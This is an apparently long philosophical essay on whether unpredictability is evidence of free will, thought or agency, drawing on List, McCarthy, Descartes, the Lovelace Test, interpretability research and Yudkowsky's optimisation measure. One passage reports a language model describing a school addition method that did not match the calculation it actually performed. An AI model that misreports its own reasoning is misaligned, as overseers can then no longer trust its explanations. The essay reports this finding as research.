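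His test has four questions. Am I a decider? Do I use recursive reasoning, in which I reason about my own reasoning? Can I at least partly simulate my own behaviour and other people's? Can I predict my own decisions? Someone who truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that she has free will, and a program could also pass the test.

Under the theorem, people can still predict some of their own decisions. Someone who has eaten porridge every morning for twenty years knows what she will choose tomorrow. Krumm and Müller quote Lloyd's summary that you can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all deciders all the time. As Lloyd makes clear, his test measures only whether a decider will tend to believe that it is free. Bringsjord's distinction therefore applies here too, since a machine could pass while wrongly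 believing that it is free.

### A prediction in a safe

The physicists Krumm and Müller use a story to separate freedom from speed. John Smith is an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his flat and his brain perfectly, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and start a simulation of what he will do. John knows nothing about the computer until he has eaten. Krumm and Müller assume in the story that physics is deterministic and computable.

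If the simulation is fast, the computer finishes before breakfast, and the scientists can show John afterwards that it had predicted the omelette half an hour before he thought of his wife. If the simulation is slow, it finishes after breakfast, and John can watch them open the safe and find the omelette on the screen. In both cases, the computer derived his decision from the previous night's data, without any contact with him that morning.

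Krumm and Müller leave open whether this shows that John lacks free will. They argue only that the answer should be the same in both cases, which seems right. John would have no reason to feel freer if the scientists' computer were slow. Irreducibility only prevents the computer from finishing much sooner than John does, so it can't be what makes him free.

They suggest asking what happens inside the safe. If the computer got its answer by an unrelated method, then John's memories may not have been as important to his decision as he thought. If it had to reproduce those memories step by step, then in a sense the computer also had to think about his wife. In that case, John's thoughts were the source of the decision both in the kitchen and in the safe.

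They conjecture that the second case is typical. Let T be any program, x its input, and U a universal computer, which can reproduce the output of every program from a description of it, p_T:

U(p_T, x) = T(x).

The conjecture is that for most programs T, U can only do this by some form of step-by-step simulation of T. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. Textbook universal computers work this way, but the conjecture concerns all universal computers, including ones nobody has thought of. Krumm and Müller could not prove it, and much of their paper is about stating it precisely. One difficulty is that each universal computer may have its own exceptions, so John's program might be an exception for some computers and not for others.

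Even a proof would fall far short of showing that John is free. If most programs are the source of their outputs in this sense, then so are most programs that shuffle symbols to no purpose. John's sourcehood matters because the computer would have to reproduce, among other things, his grief and his taste in food. An observer who knew only that a system had computational sourcehood would not know whether it had anything like these.

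### Checking a proof about autonomy

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the bolder claim that unpredictability is "constitutive of what it means to be a truly autonomous agent". Azadi presents this as a mathematical result, arguing that an autonomous system must be able to carry out any computation, that some questions about its future are therefore undecidable, and that this makes it computationally irreducible.

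The trouble begins with the definition of irreducibility. Let P be a process and i its input. Azadi calls P irreducible if, for almost all inputs,

K(P(i) | i) ≥ time taken by P on i − c,

where c is a constant and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the result P(i) when given i. But P is itself a program that produces P(i) when given i. If it is 500 digits long, then K can never be much more than 500, even on inputs that make P run for a billion steps. The inequality therefore fails for any process whose running time keeps growing with its input. Rule 30, the standard candidate for irreducibility, doesn't satisfy it. A short program can take a very long time to run, and this definition confuses its length with its running time.

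The first theorem has a different problem, because its definition of autonomy seems to include predictable machines. Azadi counts a system as autonomous if its internal state does not depend only on the current input, if its actions come partly from that state, and if information flows both ways between it and its surroundings. A vending machine seems to qualify. It stores how much money you have put in, its response to the next coin depends on that total, and it takes in coins and gives out cans. Yet it has a finite number of internal states, so an engineer with enough time could answer every question about its future behaviour.

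Azadi tries to exclude such cases by adding that the system aims to achieve arbitrary goals, and then argues that any such system must be a universal computer. The proof sets the agent's decision rule to match the rules of a universal computer. But the definition guarantees only that the agent has some decision rule, such as the vending machine's rule about coins. The argument therefore shows that somebody could build an autonomous system that is universal, but not that every autonomous system is. If "arbitrary goals" means that the system can already do anything a computer can, the theorem assumes its own conclusion.

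The proof of a later theorem goes from undecidability to irreducibility by considering single starting states whose future is undecidable. No such states exist, because a program that just prints the right answer settles any single case, as with the halting problem. The proof also assumes, without constructing it, a procedure it needs for confirming every "no".

Part of the argument is still sound. If a system is a universal computer with unlimited memory, no single method can answer every question about its future. This is essentially Turing's 1936 result, and it applies to any general-purpose computer if we ignore its memory limits. By this standard, computers should count as autonomous. Yet Azadi states, as part of another definition, that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, however complex they are. The paper cites another author for this claim and does not derive it from the theorems.

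Even if Azadi had proved everything, the result would be that agents are unpredictable, not that unpredictable things are agents. Inferring agency from unpredictability requires the second claim, to which Rule 30, the weather and a pair of dice all seem to be counterexamples.

### Predictable people

There are also good reasons to doubt that free agents must be unpredictable. In 1521 Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Church, and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett, who thought that free will does not require being able to act otherwise, counted this as a free choice because Luther took full responsibility for it. List also counts it as free, but because he thinks Luther could have given in. Doing so would have meant abandoning his values, which Luther was not prepared to do. Kane accepts that Luther may have been unable to give in by then,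 but thinks the act could still be free if undetermined choices earlier in his life had made him the man he was.

These three philosophers disagree about what free will is, but none of them thinks Luther would have been less free if a friend had correctly guessed the night before what he would say.

List offers himself as a more ordinary example. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants. His friends know this and can predict his order, but he still makes the choice himself. In a September 2026 revision of his paper, List devotes a section to this argument, against several writers who think that a system has to be unpredictable to have free will. He writes that people are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others can understand.

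Predicting an action correctly does not make it inevitable. Suppose a friend predicts on Monday that a woman will order lemonade on Friday, and seals the prediction in an envelope. The friend may be right, but the envelope does nothing to stop her from ordering beer. If she were going to order beer, the friend's prediction would be wrong. Some people find prediction threatening because they feel that if it is already true on Monday that she will order lemonade, she must order it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* explains that philosophers generally regard this as a mistake, since something can be true without being necessary.

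Machines can also predict people. Aaronson once wrote a program for a class at Berkeley that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, while the person tried to press them as randomly as possible. A simple program of this kind can look at the last five presses, which have 32 possible patterns, and guess the key that usually followed that pattern before. This works because people alternate too often and fall into habits. Aaronson's program was right about 70% of the time. Random guessing would get at least 70 of 100 presses right only about four times in 100,000. Aaronson recalls that the program predicted one student correctly only half the time, and that the student said he had just used his free will.

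The joke works because a coin would have done equally well. The other students also chose their keys, but they were bad at choosing randomly. If unpredictability were the measure of freedom, anyone could become freer by using a table of random digits to decide which key to press.

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described a much more ambitious predictor, called Centaur, in *Nature*. They further trained a language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not encountered in training better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for the task. Its predictions are probabilities, and most of the choices were between a few options in a laboratory.

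Critics doubt that Centaur works at all like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated as many as 256. Other researchers removed the task descriptions and found that it still predicted many choices well, apparently from patterns in each person's earlier answers.

If the critics are right, Centaur predicts choices without reproducing the thoughts behind them, which makes it a small example of what ought to worry John in Krumm and Müller's story. The worry would be mild, because Centaur only needs to get the odds roughly right for a choice between two buttons, whereas the computer in the safe has to pick the right breakfast from thousands. Also, predicting a person's choice from their habits does not show that they had no reason for it. List's friends may have forgotten why he avoids alcohol and still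 predict that he will, because they remember that he always does.

### List's three conditions

If unpredictability is neither enough for free will nor required for it, a theory of free will needs other conditions. List's are intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Under his test for control, when I raise my hand to vote at a meeting, my intention controls the movement if I would not have raised my hand without it, and would still have raised my hand with it in slightly different circumstances. The robot steered by radium decay fails this test because, even if it had something like an intention to turn right, it would still turn left whenever an atom decayed.

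Determinism seems to conflict with the second condition, since only one thing can happen next in a deterministic system. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. A woman who likes tea and coffee equally and hasn't decided which to have could be in any of an enormous number of detailed brain states. Perhaps half of them would lead to tea and half to coffee. Only one drink is possible given her exact brain state, but both are possible given only what we say about her as an agent. List thinks the agent-level sense of "possible" is the one that matters for free will, because our best explanations of what people do describe them as agents choosing between options.

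This makes alternative possibilities very common. The description "the ball is running round the rim" also fits an enormous number of exact states, which between them lead to every number on a roulette wheel. So the wheel has alternative possibilities at this level, and an unpredictable machine will usually have many. List needs the other two conditions to exclude the wheel, and they do, because supposing that the ball wanted to land on 17 explains nothing about the spin.

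Incompatibilists, who think that free will can't exist if everything is determined, will object that the woman's brain was in one particular state, and that this state led her to order tea. They will say that other brain states fitting the same description show what might have happened if she had been slightly different, not what she could have done as she was. List could reply that nobody explains an order for tea by listing brain cells, and that explanations in economics, history and law all rely on the assumption that people have options. Both sides agree about what happens in the brain but disagree about what it takes for someone to be able to do something. Like List, nearly 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey he cites described themselves as compatibilists.

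List denies that a simple chess computer has free will. This is awkward because the computer considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best, which sounds like choosing between options in pursuit of a goal. He says we should ascribe free will only when treating something as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better than any other account does. He thinks we can explain the chess computer just as well by saying that a fixed rule takes it from each position to the next, and he says the same of a thermostat.

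But there are about 10⁴⁴ possible chess positions, so nobody could write out the rule as a list. In practice we have to say that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which refers to the options and the goal again. List concedes in a footnote that someone could object on these grounds. The thermostat is a much better example for him, because "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" describes everything it does.

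List adds that an AI system could qualify in the same way as a person does if it became so complex that explaining it without mentioning beliefs and goals was practically impossible. For List, the explanation in terms of beliefs and goals also has to work, and when it does, it usually makes a system easier to predict. Being too complicated to explain as a mechanism is therefore not enough. The wheel's spins are too complicated for a gambler to explain, but he gains nothing by ascribing beliefs to the wheel.

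### McCarthy and the chess program

John McCarthy, who helped to found artificial intelligence as a field and gave it its name, had no objection to saying that chess programs have free will. He described it as "a minimal kind", compared with the large amount that people have and the complete lack of it in a car. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), McCarthy divides a decision into two parts. First the system works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. Then it picks the action with the result it prefers. For two actions a and b in a situation s, its choice is

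a if it prefers Result(a, s) to Result(b, s), and otherwise b.

One of McCarthy's examples is greedy John, who can get either two million dollars or one million. John prefers more money to less, so he is certain to take the two million. Anyone who knows his preference can predict this, but McCarthy still counts the choice as free will because John compared the two results.

McCarthy (2000) explains how a machine can be able to do something it certainly won't do. Suppose machine A sends a number to machine B, which adds it to a total that starts at 0. A's rule makes it send 2, so B's total goes to 2 and never comes down. McCarthy imagines disconnecting A's rule and sending numbers to B in A's place. We could then send 1, which would bring B's total to 1, so he says that A can put B at 1 but won't. "Can" has an exact meaning here even though everything in the example is determined.

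This meaning is thin because it depends on where A is connected and ignores what goes on inside A, so a stuck switch might count as able to turn on the light. This is why McCarthy's later account looks inside the system. A chess program that compares the consequences of its moves has his simple kind of free will. McCarthy says that a program that looks up each position in a table prepared in advance would not have free will, even if it always made the same moves. Ken Thompson had built programs of this second kind for endgames with five pieces or fewer. An observer could not tell the two kinds apart by trying to predict their moves, because they are equally predictable.

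McCarthy thought that hardly any animals compare consequences, and he proposed an experiment to test whether apes do. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a treat off a shelf. The treat bounces down past six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can point either way, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape learns from 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without further practice, it has probably worked out where the treat will go. A successful ape makes the correct choice every time, so an observer who can follow the bounces could predict what it will do.

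He was also impatient with theories that look for freedom in physics. He remarked that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices, not of the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics or chaos.

Incompatibilists would reject both accounts. On their view, greedy John and the chess program could not have done anything else in the sense that matters, however many options they compared, and List's woman could not have had coffee. But they don't think unpredictability would make a machine free either. A pseudorandom generator that no one can predict is as fully determined as a thermostat, so for them it is no closer to being free. Carstensen distinguishes a further group, the hard incompatibilists, who think free will is incompatible with both determinism and chance, and who would deny that the machine is free whatever it contained.

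Kane, an incompatibilist, gives chance a role in free will, so for him it matters whether a system is really undetermined. If engineers replaced a language model's pseudorandom generator with a radioactive source, they would remove one of his reasons for denying that the model is free. Users would notice no difference, because they couldn't predict its next word before the change either. Kane would still want to know whether the model was trying to do two things at once and cared which one it did.

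## Is a surprising answer evidence of thought?

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes considered how to tell a person from a machine made to look and move like one. He could easily imagine a machine that uttered words, or even one that asked what we wanted when touched in one place and cried out that it was hurt when touched in another. But he thought no machine could arrange its words to give a fitting reply to whatever someone said in its presence, as "men of the lowest grade of intellect" can.

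Descartes added a second test. A machine might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps time better than we do, but it would fail at others, and the failures would show that it did not act from knowledge. He thought reason works on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and no machine could have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

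Neither test depends on surprise. If someone asks the way to the station, correct directions are a fitting reply even if she could have guessed half of them.

Descartes's reason for expecting machines to fail now looks weak. A computer can run any number of programs without being rewired, and a language model uses the same billions of numbers to answer questions about cooking and philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that Descartes would have believed that no machine can reply fittingly to whatever we say, and that only things that think can do so. If a machine did reply fittingly, he would have to give up the first belief, and then either accept that the machine thinks or give up the second belief too.

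Descartes also read too much into animals' inability to converse. He concluded that they have no reason at all because magpies and parrots can utter words but can't hold a conversation. But the ape in McCarthy's proposed experiment could work out where a treat will fall without saying anything. Appropriate conversation may be good evidence of thought, even though plenty of thinking happens without it.

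### Three replies about soup

The linguist Noam Chomsky developed Descartes's observation into an account of what he calls the creative aspect of language use. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, explains that ordinary speech has three features on this account, and is creative only if it has all of them at once:

- It is unbounded, because there is no limit to the number of different things a speaker can say.
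- It is stimulus-free, because a speaker's surroundings and bodily state may prompt a remark but do not fix what it will be.
- It is appropriate, because it suits the situation and other people recognise that it does.

Unpredictability is part of Chomsky's account of stimulus-freedom, an idea he defended in 1959 when he criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner for explaining speech as responses to stimuli. If a man looking at a red chair says "red", Skinner can call the colour the stimulus, and if the man says "chair", Skinner can name the chair instead. But we can identify the stimulus only after the man has spoken, so it does not help us predict what he will say.

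It is only a part, though. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that her sister is arriving in ten minutes and she has burnt the soup, and asks what she can do. Here are three possible replies:

- "That must be difficult for you."
- "Eleven umbrellas married the Tuesday."
- "Pour off the top without scraping the pan, and tell her it's smoked."

A machine could produce the sympathetic sentence from a store of phrases, and the same sentence would suit a lost cat or a broken window. The sentence about umbrellas is much harder to predict. If a program drew each of its five words at random from a list of 1,000, the chance of guessing them all would be one in 10¹⁵. The sentence is new and the question did not determine it, but it does not help the woman whose soup burnt.

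She probably couldn't have guessed the exact wording of the advice about pouring off the top, but an experienced cook might have expected something like it. So the reply that gives the best evidence of thought is not the least predictable one. Much of that evidence comes from how the reply would change with the question. If she had burnt some toast, there would be nothing to pour off, and a neighbour who was thinking would have suggested something else. Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, made a similar point in 1668. One of his reasons for believing that another body had a mind like his was that it gave him new ideas related to what he already had in mind.

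Chomsky goes further in an essay in the journal Inference, where he summarises Descartes as holding that a machine may be impelled to act in a certain way but cannot be inclined to. He regards ordinary speech as neither determined nor random, and doubts that science can explain it. We can use his three features without accepting these views. However, it would be hard to check from outside whether anyone's speech is free of stimuli in that strong sense.

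### The Lovelace Test

In his 1950 paper, Turing proposed that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions archival evidence that he knew of Descartes's test when he wrote it. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complain that Turing's test encourages trickery, because the programmers who attempt it know that they are only trying to fool the judges. They propose the Lovelace Test in its place. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, states it as follows. A machine a, designed by h, passes if and only if:

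1. a produces an output o;
2. a produces o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
3. h, or someone with h's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how a produced o.

The requirement that the machine can repeat the process excludes lucky accidents. A blog post, *The Lovelace Test Responds*, quotes the example of a factory robot that mistakenly fixes a spare tyre to a car's bumper, giving some designers the idea for a new kind of car. Nobody would credit the robot with inventing it. The mistake in the example could be caused by a hardware fault or a programmer's bug. A bug would make the robot do the same thing every time, so this requirement might not exclude it. But the programmers could find the bug, and the robot would then fail the test because they could explain what it did.

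A programmer can be surprised by an output and still be able to explain it. Marks, in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, accepts that programs often produce unexpected results, and asks whether the programmer can explain them in hindsight. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) also warns that surprising results are not the same as creativity. When a circuit surprised Turing because he had forgotten one of his assumptions, he could trace the mistake afterwards, so the circuit would not have passed the Lovelace test.

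But whether a machine passes depends on how detailed an explanation must be. The developers of a language model can always explain that the network calculated some probabilities and a program picked a word. If that is enough, no language model will ever pass. If they must also describe the methods the network learned in training, dull outputs will pass along with brilliant ones, since for years nobody could have described the method a language model uses to add 36 and 59. Riedl reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. So a machine's result may depend mostly on how long its designer has to look for an explanation.

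Thompson's evolved circuit is a counterexample. It seems to pass the test, since it worked reliably in his laboratory and he couldn't fully explain how. But its task was to tell a high tone from a low one, which requires no more thought than a smoke alarm needs to detect smoke. A defender of the test could reply that the output must be creative, such as a story or a proof. But then the quality of the output would be the evidence of thought, and it's unclear what the designer's inability to explain it would add.

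A program can also stop passing the test without changing. Suppose a program writes a lullaby in March, and its designer can't explain how it did so until June. The program would still write the same lullaby, but it would no longer pass. If passing meant that the program was thinking, the designer's explanation would have stopped it from thinking. It is more sensible to treat passing as evidence, and to conclude that she has lost a reason to believe that the program thinks.

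Even so, whether she has lost a reason should depend on what she found. Finding that the program had copied an old lullaby and changed two notes would count against thought, while finding that it had compared forty endings and kept the one that best resolved the melody would count in favour. Under the Lovelace Test, both discoveries count the same. With people, though, we can take an explanation as evidence of thought. A teacher who suspects that a pupil copied a proof may ask her how she came up with it, and be reassured if she can explain.

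Bringsjord and his colleagues could say that their condition keeps us from crediting a machine with its designer's ideas. That concern is reasonable for canned replies, whose author already had the thought. But a designer can explain how a program reached a result without having had the idea. Samuel could have printed the scores that led his checkers program to a particular move, and he still would not have found the move himself.

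Stavrovsky (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity*, objects that the Lovelace Test and a later version of it cannot prove that a machine thinks, because both are behaviourist, meaning that they rely on outward behaviour. The original test doesn't rely on behaviour alone, because two identical machines could get different results if one had a less knowledgeable designer. But a judge can apply either version without learning anything about how the machine produced its output.

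### Unpredictable questions

In the later version, which is Riedl's own, a human evaluator asks the machine for a certain type of work, such as a story or a painting, and lists constraints that it must satisfy. One of his examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The work need not be any better than an unskilled person could manage.

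To compare machines, each evaluator sets one constraint, then two, then three, and stops when the machine fails. If evaluator i stops at test nᵢ and H is the set of evaluators, the machine's score is

Σᵢ nᵢ / |H|.

Riedl describes this score as the average number of challenges passed, but since nᵢ is the test that the machine failed, the average number passed is one lower than the score. If three evaluators stop at tests 4, 6 and 8, the score is 6 and the machine has passed five tests on average. He does not set a score at which a machine counts as intelligent. In 2014 no story program could pass, but current chatbots can write the story about the cat in seconds.

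Riedl's test instead requires a request that the machine's makers couldn't foresee, so they can't have stored a reply to it. The answer need not be unpredictable to anyone. The evaluator may have a fair idea of what a good answer would contain, because she wrote the constraints. Descartes's test works in the same way, because the machine has to cope with whatever anyone says to it.

### How a model found a rhyme

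A good reply to an unforeseen question is still indirect evidence of thought, since we have to guess how the machine produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) describes an attempt by researchers, mostly at Anthropic, to find out how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its replies. When they asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

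A language model produces text one fragment at a time, so it might have improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this. They investigated in three steps:

1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculations using 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable things such as a word or a sound.
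2. They traced which features had strengthened or weakened others on the way to the output, and kept the most important connections. Because this diagram describes an imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the model itself.
3. They returned to the original model, suppressed or strengthened some of the features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

Researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. Interfering with the features had an effect only at the line break.

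Lindsey and colleagues then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the corresponding word. One poem began with a silver moon casting its gentle light. The model's own next line ended in "night", but with the "green" feature inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

In another experiment, the model correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised that answer, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They concluded that it did take the two steps, but also used some shortcuts that linked Dallas more directly to the answer.

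These experiments support ascribing some thought to the model, at least in the minimal sense, because its steps depended on what the information was about. Under the Lovelace Test, the same experiments would count against the model. Before the study, nobody at Anthropic could explain how the model arrived at "rabbit", so the couplet had a fair claim to pass. The researchers weakened that claim when they discovered that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

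Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presents the result as a challenge to the view that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete. The model does still predict one fragment after another, but we can't infer from this how it arrives at each one, just as a chess player moves one piece at a time whether or not she has a plan.

### How far the evidence goes

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the requests they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the method missed some plans or because the model doesn't always plan. Their second network imitates the model imperfectly and doesn't show how the model moves information from one word to another. Even in the successful cases, they think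 they found only a small part of what the model was doing.

Some of the interventions were also unnaturally strong. For example, making the model give a word's synonym instead of its opposite required making the synonym features six times as active as in an ordinary request. This shows that the features can change the answer, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The timing of the "rabbit" features is better evidence on this point, because they were active before anyone intervened.

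The study also gives a reason not to rely on a model's own account of its thinking. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the total at about 92, while others determined from the 6 and 9 that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Although this reply suited the question, it was a false description of the calculation.

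### The recombination objection

Like Descartes, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues used parrots as an example of speech without understanding. In 2021 they called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string together pieces of their training text, partly by chance, without understanding them. This view easily explains the advice about the soup. Some recipes recommend pouring off the top of burnt soup, and there are jokes about calling burnt food smoked. On this view, a program could combine the two into a new and apt reply without understanding soup.

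Carchidi makes a related argument using Chomsky's three features. He accepts that language models can combine words in endless new ways, but calls this a weak kind of unboundedness because it doesn't require them to understand what the words mean. He also considers them bound to stimuli, because a model given text produces a likely continuation and can't decide to stay silent or start a conversation. He adds that picking words partly at random doesn't free the model from stimuli.

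Carchidi is right about the randomness. But a speaker's ability to decline to answer has more to do with her freedom than with whether she is thinking. A student in an oral exam has to answer the questions, and she may be thinking hard. Carchidi's argument about the appropriateness of the models' replies has a similar weakness. He argues that the replies fit only because developers trained the models to serve users' purposes. A doctor's advice serves a purpose too, and this doesn't show that she gave it without thinking.

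Some of the other research he cites bears more directly on understanding. In a 2023 study, Dentella and colleagues asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical. The models did only slightly better than chance and gave unstable answers. Hu and colleagues replied that the study had given the models and the human participants different tasks. The models are also old now, so the result may not apply to newer ones. But it makes sense to look for inconsistency, because someone who understands a rule should apply it the same way each time.

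People also make new sentences out of old words, so recombination alone can't be the problem. What guides the choice of words matters more. If a model puts words together only because they often occur near each other, it isn't thinking even in a minimal sense.

Lindsey and colleagues have some evidence that a language model does more than put certain words together out of habit. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English request, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. A habit of putting certain English words together would not explain the change in the Chinese answer.

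They also found that the model's feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. If the model had memorised the reference, the swap should have made no difference.

Other results would have favoured the objection, for instance if the model had kept answering "Austin" after the researchers replaced Texas with California, or if its best lines had closely copied lines in its training text. It would also count against understanding if a model's answers became wrong whenever someone reworded a question without changing its meaning.

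An invented game would be a harder test. Suppose a researcher makes up a four-player card game and asks a model who wins each of twenty hands. The chance of guessing all twenty correctly is about one in a trillion. She then reverses one rule and asks again. If the model changes exactly the answers that depend on that rule, it can't have copied them, because nobody had written about the game. If it keeps naming the player who would win at whist, the objection looks much stronger.

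A critic could still say that a successful model had only recombined ways of reasoning from its training text. That may be true, but a law student does something similar when she applies what she has learned to a new case, and we don't usually deny that she is thinking.

### Thought without experience

Some critics would not accept any of these results, because they take "understanding" to involve conscious experience. People often conflate the two. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci name thought and consciousness together as things that Turing's test supposedly detects. In an interview published by Mind Matters (2020), Bringsjord suggested that consciousness is "part of the equation" for deep creativity.

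But how a system reaches an answer is a separate question from whether it experiences anything. A woman who gives up on a crossword clue may have the answer come to her an hour later, presumably because something in her kept working on it without her being aware of it. A man lying awake with toothache has a vivid experience but may not be working anything out. Similarly, the "rabbit" features may have been part of a plan whether or not the model experienced anything, and Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on the couplet could not show whether it did.

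## What evidence tells an agent from a random device?

Lindsey and colleagues could look for a plan inside a language model because they had access to its calculations. Usually an observer has only a system's behaviour to go on. That behaviour is evidence of agency only if it is likelier given an agent than without one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the change in the odds when we observe some behaviour E:

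odds of agency after E = odds before E × P(E | agent) / P(E | no agent).

Here P(E | agent) is the probability of E if the system is an agent. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a night guard notices a small box on wheels moving around a warehouse, and puts the odds that it is an agent at 1 to 100. (The numbers in this example are made up.) The box keeps surprising her. If an agent and a box that turned at random would each have a 0.9 chance of surprising her, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 100 no matter how surprised she is.

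She then sees a charging socket on the far wall and wonders whether the box is trying to reach it. She pushes crates into its path several times, and each time it finds another way to the socket. If the chance of this is 0.5 for an agent and 0.001 for a box without a goal, the behavior is 500 times as likely from an agent. The odds that the box is an agent rise to 5 to 1, or about 83%.

The figure of 0.001 has to cover every way the box could reach the socket without being an agent, not just random turning. If a colleague might be steering it by remote control, the figure should be much higher. The guard also has to identify the socket as a possible goal before the box gets there, because wherever a wandering box stops, someone can claim afterwards that the spot was its goal.

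### Predictable ends and unpredictable means

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes the pattern that the guard should look for. Yudkowsky was too weak a chess player to predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. His best guess at the next move would have been the same if an ordinary grandmaster had been playing. But he would expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov was the stronger player therefore helped him predict the result of the game without helping him predict the moves.

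Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident they will arrive. He would be equally confident if they had set out from another part of the city and taken completely different roads. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives well enough and knows the way.

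*[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a post that reopened the discussion, objects that coins show the same pattern. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads, and nobody thinks the coin is aiming for this. A casino's income from a roulette wheel is predictable in the same way.

We can tell an agent from a random device by interfering and seeing whether it compensates. A driver who meets a closed road takes another road to the same airport. A fair coin doesn't compensate in this way. If the first 100 of 1,000 planned tosses all land heads, we should expect 550 heads in total, which is the first 100 plus half of the remaining 900.

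A reader of the original post raised the case of a pinball, which bounces unpredictably off the bumpers but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will finish, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he will win. The second claim is too strong, because someone who had the right odds for every possible position could calculate his chance of winning. But nobody has those odds, and we can expect him to win just from knowing that he is good at chess and wants to win.

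Rivers are harder to dismiss because they seem to get round obstacles. If a landslide blocks a valley, the water rises behind it and eventually flows over or past it. This happens only because more water keeps arriving and moves downhill whenever it can. Water never climbs a small rise to reach a longer descent on the other side. The River Jordan ends in the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level. A hiker who wanted to reach the Mediterranean from the same spot would climb the hills in between.

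Even a thermostat passes the test of interference, because the heating runs for longer if someone opens a window. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room next Tuesday without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and the number of guests. One of Yudkowsky's readers concluded that predictable ends and unpredictable means are not strange, because every control system has them. This seems right, so the pattern can distinguish a goal-seeking system from a coin without showing that the system has anything like a mind.

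### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a system steers towards its goal. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst by the system's preferences. Let f be the fraction of them that are at least as good as the one that happened. The system's optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(1/f).

If the warehouse floor has 1,024 squares and the box ends up on the only one with a socket, then f is 1/1,024, or 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Reaching the better half of the floor would be 1 bit, and each further bit halves the size of the target.

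Yudkowsky connects this measure with Bayes' rule, because f is the probability of doing at least this well by picking an outcome at random. A highly optimised outcome is therefore very unlikely without something that optimises. A reader objected that the likelihood ratio also needs the probability of the outcome if an agent is present. Suppose we know that any agent in the warehouse would achieve at least 100 bits. Then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an agent, even though chance would produce one at least that good only once in 1,024 times.

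The measure also requires us to know what the system prefers. According to Yudkowsky, a goal must shorten the description of what happens. "He is driving to the airport" is short, and it lets us predict where the car will be in an hour. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, the exact sequence she gets has a probability of about one in a billion, so we could say that a mind wanted that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. But stating that goal means writing out all 30 results, which doesn't shorten the description.

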